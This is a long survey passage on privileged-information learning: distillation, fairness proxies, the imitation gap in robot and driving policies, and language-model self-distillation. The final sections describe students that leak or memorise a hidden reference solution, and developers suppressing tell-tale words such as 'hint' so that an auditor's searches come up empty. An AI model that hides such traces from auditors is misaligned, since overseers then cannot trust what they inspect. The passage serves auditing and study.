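The teacher's errors do not average out in this way. If the teacher gives 50% where the correct figure is 30%, the soft labels average 70%. A student that only imitates the teacher ends up at 70%, and one with $\lambda = 0.5$ at 65%, however much data it has. So a teacher's correct knowledge mostly helps the student learn from fewer examples, but a consistent mistake can remain permanently.

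*A Generalized Meta-loss function for regression and classification using privileged information* (Asif, Dawood and Minhas, 2018) reduced this risk by giving the teacher less weight on examples where its prediction is far from the true value. The researchers trained a model to predict how strongly two proteins bind from their sequences alone, with a teacher that also received their three-dimensional structures, and reported better results than the best existing predictor. The dataset contained only 144 protein complexes, and with so little data a teacher is most likely to help, but differences due to chance can also be large.

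### Do the extra features really help?

Provodin, van den Akker and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, argued that many reported gains from privileged information have other explanations. They examined generalized distillation and a method that trains one network with two outputs that share its earlier layers. One output receives the extra features, and only the other is used after training.

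| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Train on more data | Whether the gain depends on a small sample |
| Train for longer | Whether the ordinary model had simply not finished learning |
| Replace the extra features with zeros | Whether the gain comes from the model's design |

Provodin and colleagues traced the apparent gains to small samples, short training, changes in architecture and a quirk of scaling. On four real datasets, they found that leading methods failed to transfer useful knowledge. They concluded there was little good evidence for transfer and urged developers to be cautious. The journal version, Provodin et al. (2025), reached the same conclusion.

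The test with zeros is the most damaging, because a gain that remains in that test cannot have come from the extra information. The other two controls leave more room for disagreement. Vapnik and Izmailov promised faster learning, so a gain that disappears with more data is roughly what their theory predicts. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had also seen the benefit get smaller as the number of examples grew, in an experiment where students received shrunken images of handwritten digits and teachers received the full-size images.

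One of Vapnik and Izmailov's experiments shows why controls matter. The task was to spot targets in wide-angle, low-resolution aerial video, with close-up footage available only for training. They computed 15 features from the wide-angle video and 116 from the close-ups, trained formulas to estimate each of the 116 from the 15, and gave the classifier all 131 numbers. With 192 training examples, this closed almost 70% of the gap in error between a classifier limited to the wide-angle features and one that used the real close-up features. The benefit grew as the training set went from 64 to 192 examples, which counts against the idea that such gains exist only in the smallest samples. But the classifier had many more inputs than the one it beat, and a fair control would have added 116 formulas trained on something irrelevant.

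Other researchers are more optimistic than Provodin and colleagues. *On Efficiency of Learning Under Privileged Information* (Nouretdinov, 2022) had already argued that the improvements from privileged information are not accidental. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) argues that privileged information can speed up and improve the training of large general-purpose models. Its method gradually replaces the privileged signal with the model's own estimate of it, so the model learns to work without the original signal.

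*Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) divides the dispute into two questions. The first is how much potential the extra features have, measured as the difference in error between a model that never has them and one that keeps them after deployment. The second is how much of this potential the deployed model realizes, which depends on how the developer removes the features. A bad method can lose all of it. In Lopez-Paz and colleagues' noisy-feature problem, the potential was large, with 90% accuracy with the extra features and 68% without, but the student realized almost none of it. Bokov and colleagues estimated the potential from training data alone, and their estimate tracked the gains in tests on two kinds of statistical model. They say there is still no general explanation of how and when useful knowledge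 transfers. *PG-SFT* (2026) also concludes from earlier studies that stronger privileged features do not necessarily produce better students.

If the extra features used in training did not improve a model's accuracy, that is only mildly reassuring to an auditor. Two equally accurate classifiers can make mistakes on different people, so the extra features could change who gets a wrong answer even if the number of errors stays the same. Developers sometimes want this change, as when they use a protected attribute to make a classifier fairer.

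### A blind model can act on what it never receives

US employment law recognizes two forms of discrimination involving protected attributes such as sex and race. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. To avoid both, some developers use the attribute during training to even out results across groups, but withhold it from the finished model.

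Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, showed that withholding the attribute may change very little. Let $z$ be the attribute and $x$ everything else in an application. If some function $g$ of the other features determines the attribute, so that $z = g(x)$, then any rule $f(x,z)$ has an equivalent that never receives $z$:

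$$\tilde f(x) = f(x, g(x))$$

Suppose an employer requires 5 years of experience from women and 11 from men. If every woman in the applicant pool had hair longer than 12 inches and every man had shorter hair, the employer could instead require 5 years from people with long hair and 11 from everyone else. Both rules would produce the same decision about every applicant, so no test on those applicants could distinguish them. Lipton and colleagues argue that the hair-length rule should be just as suspect legally, even though it doesn't use sex.

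### The hiring rule that rewards long hair

In real data, other features usually only partly reveal a protected attribute. Lipton and colleagues simulated this with 2,000 job applicants, half of them women, and used 70% of the applicants for training. The simulated past employers had considered only years of experience. An applicant with 9 years had about a 5% chance of being hired, and one with 12 years had about a 99% chance. Men averaged 11 years and women 5, so employers had hired men at a much higher rate. Women also had longer hair on average, but hair length had not affected hiring.

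The team then trained a linear classifier on experience and hair length, using a published method that limits the correlation between an applicant's sex and their score. The classifier did not receive sex as an input. It almost equalized hiring rates among the test applicants, with women's slightly higher, by rewarding long hair. It rejected several women who had more than 12 years of experience and short hair, and accepted several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

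Hair length received so much weight because of the simulation's averages. Women had 6 years less experience than men, and their hair was about 9.7 units longer (17.5 against 7.8). To have no correlation with sex, a linear score must have the same average for both sexes. If a year of experience is worth 1 point, a unit of hair length must therefore be worth 6 / 9.7, or about 0.6 points. The table uses this weight to score two applicants against a cutoff of 16 points; the applicants and the cutoff are invented.

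| Applicant | Experience | Hair length | Past practice | Score | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with short hair | 12 years | 5 | Almost certain to be hired | 12 + 3 = 15 | Reject |
| Man with long hair | 7 years | 17 | Almost certain to be rejected | 7 + 10.2 = 17.2 | Hire |

This rule is a fully transparent policy, since anyone can read its two weights and its cutoff. An inspector would notice the weight on hair length at once, but would not find the reason for it in the rule. The weight results from the constraint that the developer imposed during training and from a column of data on applicants' sex, which the finished rule does not use. Without knowing this, an inspector might guess that past managers liked long hair or that long-haired employees had performed better. The hiring records would be evidence against the first guess, because hair had made no difference among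 applicants with equal experience.

An inspector needs to know why the rule gives weight to hair before trying to repair it. An inspector who thought the weight was a mistake might delete it, which would leave a rule based on experience and bring back the large gap in hiring rates between men and women. With data on the applicants' sex, the inspector could compare hiring rates with and without the weight on hair and make a good guess at its purpose. This comparison would not require training records, but it would require the attribute that the developer had withheld from the rule.

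### Real applicants and public datasets

Lipton and colleagues also studied about 9,000 applicants to a master's program in computer science at a large US university. The faculty had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the team created a bias in the data by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The remaining features, such as country and research interests, predicted sex only slightly better than chance.

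Even so, the constrained classifier relied on them. It rejected 43 applicants in the test data whom a classifier trained without the constraint had accepted. Five of them were women, all with features more typical of the male applicants. Many of the applicants who benefited were men with features more typical of women. The constraint raised women's admission rate only from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's.

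The alternative is to give the decision rule the attribute and set a separate cutoff for each group. Lipton and colleagues proved that, for given acceptance rates in the two groups, no blind rule (one that doesn't use the attribute) can be more accurate. Separate cutoffs always accept the highest-rated people within each group, whereas a blind rule has to reorder people by how typical of their group they appear. On five public datasets, they compared the groups' rates of positive predictions, with 100% meaning equal rates.

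| Prediction | Protected attribute | No constraint | Blind, with constraint | Separate cutoffs, equally accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Response to marketing | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit card default | Sex | 88% | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee leaves | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
| Customer leaves | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

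The constraint brought the groups closer together in three datasets and slightly further apart in two. In the credit card dataset, it also reduced accuracy from 82% to 74%. These failures may be specific to the method, which only approximates the constraint. A developer could truthfully report that such a model was "trained for fairness" even if the training had not made it fairer, so the policy itself needs testing.

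### What a neural network does instead

The weights of a network that works from photographs are not labeled with features such as "hair length". *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether such networks form their own estimate of a protected attribute. The researchers trained networks to recognize traits such as smiling in photographs of celebrities, with a penalty for differences between two groups' average outputs. The penalty used group labels, but the network received only the photograph.

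The team tried 72 combinations of target and protected attribute, each with 12 strengths of a penalty for treating the groups unequally. After training, they froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from the activity of the network's last layer. In 71 of the 72 combinations, a stronger penalty tended to make the attribute easier to recover, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the network's task was to predict whether people had rated a face attractive, the linear classifier's accuracy at identifying sex rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

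An auditor with the weights and a set of labeled photographs could run the same test on a finished network. But a result of 98% would be hard to interpret on its own, because sex was already recoverable about 90% of the time from networks trained with little or no penalty. Lohaus and colleagues could connect the increase to the penalty because they had trained a series of networks, and the auditor has only one.

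The team tested whether the networks' decisions depended on their estimate of sex by building a second network with one output, $f$, that predicts the target and another, $g$, that predicts the protected attribute. A weighted sum, $f + a_1 g + a_2$, reproduced the fair network's decisions about as well as retraining the fair network from a new random start did. The team then replaced each person's value of $g$ with the median value for the other group. For the fairest networks, this changed up to about 30% of decisions, while retraining alone changed about 7%. In another task, where the penalty had reduced the gap between groups only a little, few decisions changed, and the team could not tell whether the network was treating people differently.

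The two outputs can also be merged into one. Both are linear functions of the last layer's activity $h(x)$, with weights $w_f$ and $w_g$, so their weighted sum is

$$F(x) = (w_f + a_1 w_g)\cdot h(x) + \text{constant}$$

The developer can store $w_f + a_1 w_g$ as a single list of numbers and delete the output that predicts sex. The resulting network uses an estimate of sex by design, but it has the same architecture as an ordinary network, and someone who reads its final weights sees only the sum. Many pairs of lists have the same sum, so the reader cannot tell from the sum alone that one part of it was a sex classifier.

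Lohaus and colleagues think that many networks trained for fairness in these ways would be unlawful in the United States, where a 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act forbids different cutoffs on employment tests for different groups. European law gives employers more freedom to correct indirect discrimination. They read the U.S. law as applying to a system's systematic behavior, so a court could find disparate treatment without asking what the developer intended. They limit the claim to some methods and datasets, and do not expect it to hold for methods that try to remove the protected attribute from a network's internal activity. Their test cannot identify the individuals whose decisions depended on their sex, since two networks trained in the same way already disagree about some people.

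## Teachers that act on what the student cannot see

Averaging over the pathologists' reports did not harm the biopsy classifier in the long run, but averaging can harm a policy that acts. If the teacher goes left in half of the situations that look identical to the student and right in the other half, a mixture of the two actions may be wrong in every one of those situations.

Developers in robotics and driving often first train an expert that receives the simulator's full state, then train a policy with ordinary sensors to copy it, as Lee and colleagues did for their walking robot. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) lists recent examples, including humanoid robots that work from camera images. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, studied the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, where people call it "learning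 by cheating". The expert there usually receives the exact position and speed of every car and pedestrian, including those behind an obstacle, while the student receives camera images and laser distance measurements.

### The best possible copy is an average

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out what the student learns. Let $f(s)$ be everything the student receives and remembers in state $s$. If the student matches the teacher's action probabilities as closely as possible, it ends up with

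$$\pi_S(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_T(a \mid s) \,\big|\, f(s) = o\big]$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's policy and the average covers all the training states that produce the observation $o$. The student has to give the same probabilities in all of those states, so its loss there depends only on the teacher's average probabilities. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal that average.

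Suppose a camera image shows a parked truck, and in 30% of cases a pedestrian is standing behind it. The teacher knows when someone is there and brakes only in those cases. A student that sees only the image and copies the teacher as closely as possible will brake 30% of the time, whether or not anyone is there. A careful driver who couldn't see behind the truck would slow down every time as a precaution, which the teacher never does.

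A student trained with squared error, which developers often use for steering angles, learns the average of the teacher's angles in situations it cannot tell apart. If the teacher steers 20 degrees left or right around an obstacle, depending on traffic that the student's sensors miss, the student may learn to drive straight at the obstacle.

Weihs and colleagues use the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's best copy of it. Later researchers measure the gap as the performance the student loses.

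### The lighthouse

An example from Weihs and colleagues shows how large the loss can be. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and its goal is equally likely to be at either end. Suppose that each end is 11 steps away and the agent can see only one step ahead. It then has to walk 10 steps toward one end to find out where the goal is.

The teacher receives the goal's location and walks straight there in 11 steps. Without that information, the best policy is to pick a direction, walk 10 steps, look, and turn back if the goal is not there. This takes 11 steps half the time and 31 the other half, or 21 on average.

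The student does neither, because until an end comes into view, the teacher's instruction is "left" in half of the matching training situations and "right" in the other half. The best copy of the teacher therefore picks a direction at random at every step. A random step from position $x$ leads to $x+1$ or $x-1$, and the average of their squares is $x^2+1$, so the squared distance from the start grows by one per step on average. The student therefore needs 100 steps on average to get 10 steps away, whereas walking in one direction takes 10. Once an end is in view, the student copies the teacher correctly and needs another 11 steps on average, for a total of 111.

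More data or a larger network would not help, because this wandering is optimal under the training objective. The student cannot learn to search by copying the teacher, because the teacher never searches.

In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and student could each see. Students did nearly as well as possible when they could see equally far, and much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further. The largest mismatches did not always produce the worst students.

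Guessing does more harm when a mistake is dangerous. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two doors, one hiding gold worth 10 points and the other a tiger that takes away 100. Listening reveals the tiger's location but takes away 1 point. An expert that already has this information opens the right door without listening. Its imitator doesn't listen either, so it opens a door at random. Before discounting, it loses 45 points on average, while a policy that listens first gains 9.

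A critic that received both the tiger's location and the history could have rated listening correctly, as in the earlier two-door example.

### A perfect teacher that transfers nothing

A teacher can succeed every time and still leave its student unchanged. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) proves this with a task in which a checker accepts a string of bits only if they are all the same. The student chooses each bit by a fair coin flip, so a string of length $T$ passes with probability $2^{1-T}$, which is 1 in 512 for ten bits.

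During training, the student writes a complete string and the teacher receives all of it. At every position, the teacher recommends the string's last bit. If the teacher writes its own string this way, it repeats one bit ten times and always passes. But the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the student has written before it, so the teacher's recommendations average 50% for each bit at every position. The student already chooses bits with these probabilities, so training changes nothing and the student still passes 1 time in 512. The distillation loss stays at $\log 2$, about 0.69, at every position, which equals the information that the teacher's choice carries about the hidden bit.

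This result depends on the student training on strings it wrote itself. The teacher's own strings each repeat a single bit. A student trained on those would learn to choose the first bit at random and repeat it, and would pass every time.

Similarly, the lighthouse student wanders because its training situations do not reveal where the goal is. If it trained only on the teacher's walks and remembered its last move, it would learn to keep going in the direction it started, because the teacher never turns around. It would get within sight of an end in 10 steps, but would have no example of what to do if the goal were not there. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) mentions this dependence on the teacher's past actions, known as latching, as a reason why copying recorded runs gives a different policy from copying corrections to the student's own runs. The same teacher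 can therefore produce a student that wanders or one that walks in a straight line, depending on whether the student or the teacher generated the training runs.

### When copying works

The walking robot's student did well because it did not have to search for the floor's friction: ordinary walking revealed it.

Song and colleagues studied when a student can recover enough of the hidden state. In their model, an observation identifies the state except with a small probability $\delta$, when it may be misleading. If the world is deterministic, a clear observation stays useful because the student can work out what has happened since. An ideal copy of the teacher then loses performance roughly in proportion to $\delta$, however long the task lasts. Random events make old observations less useful, and in the worst case the mismatch between the teacher's behavior and the ideal copy's grows with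 the length of the task.

One team compared copying a teacher with reinforcement learning on simulated walking bodies, giving both kinds of policy a few recent observations. Without random disturbances, students that trained on their own runs with the teacher's corrections did best on all three bodies and learned faster. When the team added random noise to the motors of the humanoid and the dog, reinforcement learning did better at the higher noise levels.

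At a motor noise of 0.2, students did better copying some experts trained under more noise than copying the expert trained at that level. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog. Song and colleagues attribute it to smoother behavior. If an expert acts much the same way in neighboring states, a student that confuses those states loses little.

### How large the gaps are

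*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) measures the gap in tasks that require the student to look around. The table gives average success over five training runs. For the health boxes, success is the share collected.

| Task | Only the teacher receives | Teacher | Copy of teacher's runs | Copy with corrections on its own runs | Reinforcement learning, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
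| Find the right corner of a grid | Which of four corners is the goal | 100% | 24% | 38% | 100% |
| Cross a field of obstacles | Obstacles to the sides and behind | 100% | 12% | 15% | 100% |
| Collect five health boxes in a room | The positions of all the boxes | 100% | 28% | 84% | 78% |

The 24% in the corner task is about what a policy would achieve by walking to a random corner and staying there. On the first two tasks, policies trained without a teacher succeeded every time, so using the perfect teacher was worse than using no teacher.

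Weihs and colleagues found a similar pattern in realistic simulated homes. When the policy had to find an object, such as a baseball bat, imitation succeeded 13.6% of the time and reinforcement learning 31.6%. When the policy received the direction and distance to its goal, and so had less to search for, the two methods had similar success rates of 76.7% and 79.0%.

On a set of long routes in CARLA, the standard expert scores 73 out of 100, and the student that Nguyen and colleagues started from scored 22.5. Only part of that difference comes from the expert's extra information.

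### Mixing imitation with reward

A common repair is to copy the teacher first and then continue with reinforcement learning. Weihs and colleagues designed a task in which this can be worse than never copying. One of three doors gives 2 points and the other two take away 2 points each, while a fourth always gives 1 point but needs a ten-digit code. The teacher knows which door gives 2 points and opens it. The student doesn't know, so by copying the teacher it learns to pick among the three at random, which loses 0.67 points on average, and to avoid the fourth door. To recover, it would have to return to the fourth door and find the right code among 59,049.

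Their own method, ADVISOR, decides in each situation how much to imitate. It trains an extra output purely to copy the teacher, using only what the student receives, and measures the KL divergence $d$ from the teacher to this copy. The loss is

$$w \cdot L_{\text{imitation}} + (1-w)\cdot L_{\text{reward}}, \qquad w = e^{-\alpha d}$$

where the developer chooses $\alpha$. Suppose the teacher always goes left in some state. If the copy gives "left" a probability of 99%, then with $\alpha = 4$ the weight on imitation is $0.99^4$, or 96%. If the copy can only guess, the weight is $0.5^4$, or about 6%, and the student learns almost entirely from reward.

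In the four-door task, ADVISOR scored the full 1 point, while the best of the other methods that used the teacher averaged −0.09. In another task, the student has to cross a field of lava in the dark and can turn on a light. The teacher has a map, so it never uses the switch. ADVISOR scored 0.80 out of 1, and every other type of method scored 0. In the search for household objects, however, ADVISOR's final success rate was 29.9%, slightly below that of reinforcement learning alone.

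Unlike ADVISOR, Vuorio and colleagues' Bayesian method does not need a reward. It infers the expert's goal from the expert's behavior, adds the developer's assumption about the penalty for exploring, and trains a policy that weighs this penalty against its uncertainty about the world. In the tiger task, the developer sets the value of listening as a fraction of the best possible reward. If the fraction is low, the policy listens too little. As it approaches 1, the policy listens longer and finds the gold more often, but at 1 it never stops listening. The demonstrations contain no information about this fraction, so the deployed policy's caution depends on the value the developer chose during training. The developer must also list the states where exploring is possible. The experiments covered only small artificial worlds.

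### Teachers that a student can copy

Developers can also change the teacher. Nguyen and colleagues removed road users outside the student's camera view from their expert's inputs. They also made the expert slow down at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room around oncoming cars. The old expert had exact speeds, so it could pass safely with tiny margins that are dangerous for a student that has to estimate speeds. With the same network and amount of data, the student's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1. Both experts scored 73, so their scores would not have shown which was the better teacher.

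In *Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024), the student, a small Llama model, played a text game about household chores. The teacher, GPT-4o, received the locations of objects and the best actions, and corrected the student's moves. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to use this hidden information without revealing it, for instance by suggesting places where people usually keep mugs instead of naming the right cabinet. The student's success rate rose from 65.7% to 91% with a teacher that did this, and to 73.1% with one that used very little of the hidden information. It fell to 5.2% with a teacher that used the information too freely.

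Other methods make the teacher adjust automatically. Mammadov and colleagues tested one called SITT, which penalizes the teacher for actions the student cannot match. Students then succeeded 37%, 74% and 49% of the time on the three tasks in the table, but the teachers' success rates fell to between 93% and 95%. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) warns that changing the teacher's reward can stop the teacher from learning the task or lead it to exploit the reward.

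RAIL restricts the teacher's input without changing the reward. It trains two encoders, networks that turn the teacher's and the student's observations into lists of numbers. Training makes the two lists from the same moment more similar and lists from different moments less similar, which favors information that both the teacher and the student have. The teacher learns to act on its list, and the student later uses the same policy with its own list. Students succeeded 100%, 100% and 98% of the time.

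Mammadov and colleagues tested whether the goal's location had leaked through by training a separate network to predict it from the teacher's list in the corner task. The network was right 25.4% of the time, against 25% for guessing, but it recovered the agent's own position perfectly. When they let reinforcement learning modify the encoders, the teachers still did well, but their students' performance fell to 28%, 18% and 71%. The method has no formal guarantee, and it needs recordings of what the teacher and the student receive at the same moment.

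### What an inspector of the student can tell

A tester can find missing search behavior in the student without knowing anything about the teacher. If the tests include a situation where the policy has to look first, a policy that wanders down a corridor or picks doors at random will fail visibly, and that failure is enough to reject it.

Examining a policy alone does not reveal why it fails. A policy that never listens at the doors may have copied an expert that didn't need to listen. It may also have trained with a critic that received only the state, or with a reward that penalized listening too heavily, or its memory may be too small to use what it hears. Equal probabilities for left and right would be consistent with the averaging formula, but also with a policy that had barely trained. Each cause needs a different repair, and a larger network would not help the lighthouse student.

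Mammadov and colleagues identified the cause by retraining. Reinforcement learning with a similar network solved the corner task from the student's own observations, so lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation. When they gave the copies the teacher's observations and changed nothing else, success rose to 100% on all three tasks. Nguyen and colleagues also needed separate training runs, because watching the original student crash could not have shown how much each change would help. After the new expert had raised the score to 34.1, removing one component of the student's network raised it to 40.7, and more detailed route information raised it to 42.1.

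An inspector can get part of this benefit by comparing a short list of what the teacher received with one of what the student receives. Anything that appears only on the teacher's list, such as pedestrians behind a truck, suggests a test. In CARLA, the inspector could also read the teacher itself, because the standard expert, unlike the neural network that copies it, is a published program of hand-written rules.

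## Language models taught by a copy that sees the answer

A developer can make a privileged teacher for a language model without training a second network, by copying the model and putting the solution in the copy's prompt. This method is called on-policy self-distillation, and Robert and Qader count more than two hundred works on it and related methods. The imitation gap applies here too, but a model trained on a fixed set of questions can also memorize some of what the developer meant to withhold.

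### One round of training

In the original version for mathematics, one round goes as follows:

1. The student receives a problem and writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the student's starting weights, receives the problem, its reference solution and the student's attempt. It writes nothing. At each position in the attempt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next.
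3. The training program compares these probabilities with the student's own at the same positions, using the KL divergence $D_n$ from the opening section. A cap limits how much any one token in the vocabulary can add to the loss.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The teacher stays as it was.

Suppose the problem is 3 × 4 and the student has written "the product is". The student gives "12" a probability of 70% and "7" a probability of 20%. The teacher, which has the answer in its prompt, gives "12" a probability of 99%. The update raises the student's score for "12" and lowers its score for "7", whichever token the student wrote next.

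The method is attractive partly because the teacher can score all positions at once. Robert and Qader compare it with a standard form of reinforcement learning that samples eight attempts per problem, each up to 16,000 tokens long. Self-distillation reached similar accuracy in mathematics with one short attempt per problem. It saves less computation than this suggests, because one training step on an 8-billion-parameter model took 20.6 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for reinforcement learning with an equal budget.

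### Solutions, hints and error messages

Developers have given the teacher many things besides a worked solution. In SDPO, a variant for programming, the student writes a program, the computer runs it, and the teacher scores the program again after seeing the resulting error message. The teacher's weights also change slowly during training, whereas the original method keeps them frozen.

In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained models on customer-service and travel-planning tasks using the recorded actions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-chat-v3.1. The teacher received the stronger model's tool calls (its commands to outside software) or a hint summarizing them, but not its reasoning. Training combined self-distillation with a reward for completing the task. On travel planning, an 8-billion-parameter student succeeded 37.5%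 of the time, compared with 27.5% after reinforcement learning alone. Another company's model can therefore influence a policy through a prompt that only the teacher receives, even when the student has none of that model's text to copy.

The table shows some of the effects that Robert and Qader collected. The comparison of final answers with hints comes from *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used a larger model as the teacher. The other rows are from self-distillation.

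| What the teacher received | Effect on the student |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 59.5 on a test called C-Eval, against 63.0 with no extra information |
| Hints for each step, without the working | 71.3 on the same test |
| Full worked solution | Accuracy down by as much as 17% of its earlier level, in tests on five reasoning models |
| The student's attempt with only the wrong steps rewritten | 5.27 points better than with the worked solution |
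| Error messages | 48.8% on a programming test, against 41.2% for reinforcement learning |

The rows come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the options. Robert and Qader suggest that privileged information helps when the student could reconstruct it at test time and hurts when the student has to assume it. They acknowledge that the literature only partly supports their ranking. Penaloza and colleagues' results fit it poorly, because in their version of self-distillation the most detailed information, complete tool calls with their arguments, often worked best.

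### The part of the loss that training cannot remove

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, split the loss into a part the student can remove and a part it cannot. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.) Write $p_T(w \mid c)$ for the teacher's probability of token $w$ when its prompt contains the solution $c$, and $p_S(w)$ for the student's. The problem and the text so far are the same for both. Let $\bar p_T(w)$ be the teacher's average probability over all the solutions that could accompany that problem and text. Then

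$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_T(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_S)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(\bar p_T\,\|\,p_S) + I(Y;C)$$

The last term is the mutual information between the next token $Y$ and the hidden solution $C$, which measures how much the solution tells the teacher about the next token. The proof takes one step. Multiply and divide by $\bar p_T$ inside the logarithm:

$$\log\frac{p_T(w \mid c)}{p_S(w)} = \log\frac{p_T(w \mid c)}{\bar p_T(w)} + \log\frac{\bar p_T(w)}{p_S(w)}$$

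Averaging the first logarithm over tokens and solutions gives the mutual information, by definition. The second logarithm does not contain $c$, so averaging it gives the divergence from the average teacher to the student. Only this divergence depends on the student, and it reaches zero when the student matches the average teacher. Weihs and colleagues derived the same best copy for robots.

Suppose the student can only guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely. The teacher has the answer and is certain of it. The table gives the loss in bits.

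| Student's probability of "yes" | Loss if the answer is yes | Loss if it is no | Average | Part the student can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 1.74 | 0.74 |

A student that answers 50% has done as well as it can, but its loss is still one bit, and neither more training nor a larger network can lower it. Feng and colleagues' bit-string task also left one bit of loss at every position.

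Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in training. The divergence between student and teacher fell steadily when the teacher was a different model with the same input. When the teacher was a copy of the student that could see the solution, the divergence dropped for a few steps and then settled near its starting value.

The bit is permanent only if the student cannot find the answer. In mathematics the question usually determines the answer, so a better student can lower its loss by working it out. Yang and colleagues treat the solution as random because a problem can have many valid solutions and the student cannot see the one in the teacher's prompt. But a training set typically pairs each problem with one fixed solution, so a network with enough capacity could memorize every pair and bring its training loss to zero without learning any mathematics.

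### Why cancelling updates can still leave a trace

The difference $p_S - p_T$, which sets the update to each of the student's raw scores, splits in the same way as the loss:

$$p_S - p_T(c) = \big(p_S - \bar p_T\big) + \big(\bar p_T - p_T(c)\big)$$

The first bracket pulls the student toward the average teacher, regardless of the solution. The second bracket depends on the particular solution and averages to zero over all solutions. The expected update is therefore harmless, because it equals the update the student would receive from the average teacher.

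Suppose the student starts by answering "yes" 20% of the time. A question whose answer is yes raises the student's score for "yes" by 0.8, and one whose answer is no lowers it by 0.2. On average the score rises by 0.3, which moves the student toward 50%. At 50%, the two updates are +0.5 and −0.5. The student has nothing useful left to learn, but each question still causes a large update.

Now suppose the "yes" question is about trains and the "no" question is about ladders. The two updates cancel in the weights that respond to yes-or-no questions in general. But the weights that respond to trains are pushed only toward "yes", and those that respond to ladders only toward "no". After several passes through the data, the student answers both questions correctly, and it may answer other questions about trains and ladders the same way.

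In the two-door example, a privileged critic also produced updates of +0.5 and −0.5, but there was nothing to memorize because the reward moved at random between runs. A question in a training set has the same answer every time, so the model can memorize it.

Yang and colleagues proved that the solution-specific part averages to zero but does not vanish as the student improves. They argue, but did not prove, that it builds up into associations between questions and answers. Their reasoning is that each update starts from weights that earlier updates have changed, so pushes that would cancel in a simple average may not cancel in practice. How much remains in the weights has to be measured experimentally.

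### Models that cite a solution they never received

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model, with worked solutions from a much larger model in the same family. In one example, the trained student is asked whether a sample's mean price is within a dollar of the population mean. It is given only the question, but it assumes there are nine prices because "the reference solution uses 9 values". Later it writes that "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation", and starts again.

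References to a hidden solution became steadily more common over 100 training steps. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The team also tried passing on less of the teacher's output. The references still increased in every version, but training only on the teacher's most probable token produced the most, and training only on the student's most probable token produced the fewest.

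Yang and colleagues attribute the references to the mutual-information term, but their decomposition allows a simpler explanation for the wording. Every teacher prompt contains a reference solution, so the teacher may tend to mention one regardless of what the solution says. If the teacher gives the phrase a 2% chance at some point under every solution, the average across solutions is also 2%, and the student minimizes its loss by matching that average. The phrase would then contribute to the part of the loss that the student can remove, and the student would learn it even without memorizing any answers.

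The two effects need different tests. An auditor can find the phrase by searching the policy's outputs, but can detect memorized answers only by comparing how the policy answers training questions with how it answers similar new ones, which requires access to the training questions.

A developer can also suppress the phrase. Penaloza and colleagues noticed that teacher and student diverged very strongly on a few words referring to the privileged information, such as "hint", and they penalized the model for using them. The penalty made little difference to final performance. An auditor who searched such a model's outputs for "hint" might find nothing, although the teacher had shaped its behavior just as much in other ways.

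The early peak in accuracy is also limited as evidence, because a high learning rate can itself make training peak early and then decline. Yang and colleagues followed the original method's settings for self-distillation, including a learning rate ten times that of the reinforcement learning they compared it with. In their final results, self-distillation still averaged 52.5% on five tests, slightly above the untrained model's 51.5% and below reinforcement learning's 53.9%. All of these figures come from one model.

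### Fewer second thoughts and fewer kinds of answer

A teacher with the solution in its prompt has little need to express doubt. Robert and Qader describe evidence that such teachers favor tokens the solution already implies and give lower probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe". A student that copies this may stop checking its work, which it still needs to do because it can't see the solution. Kaur and colleagues, whose results Robert and Qader review, offer this explanation for the drop of up to 17% in reasoning models.

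An average score can hide a related loss. Robert and Qader cite a result from Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on single attempts from 71.9% to 73.4%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve but had lost some of its rarer solutions. An auditor can measure this loss from the policy's answers, but needs many answers to each problem and the earlier version for comparison.

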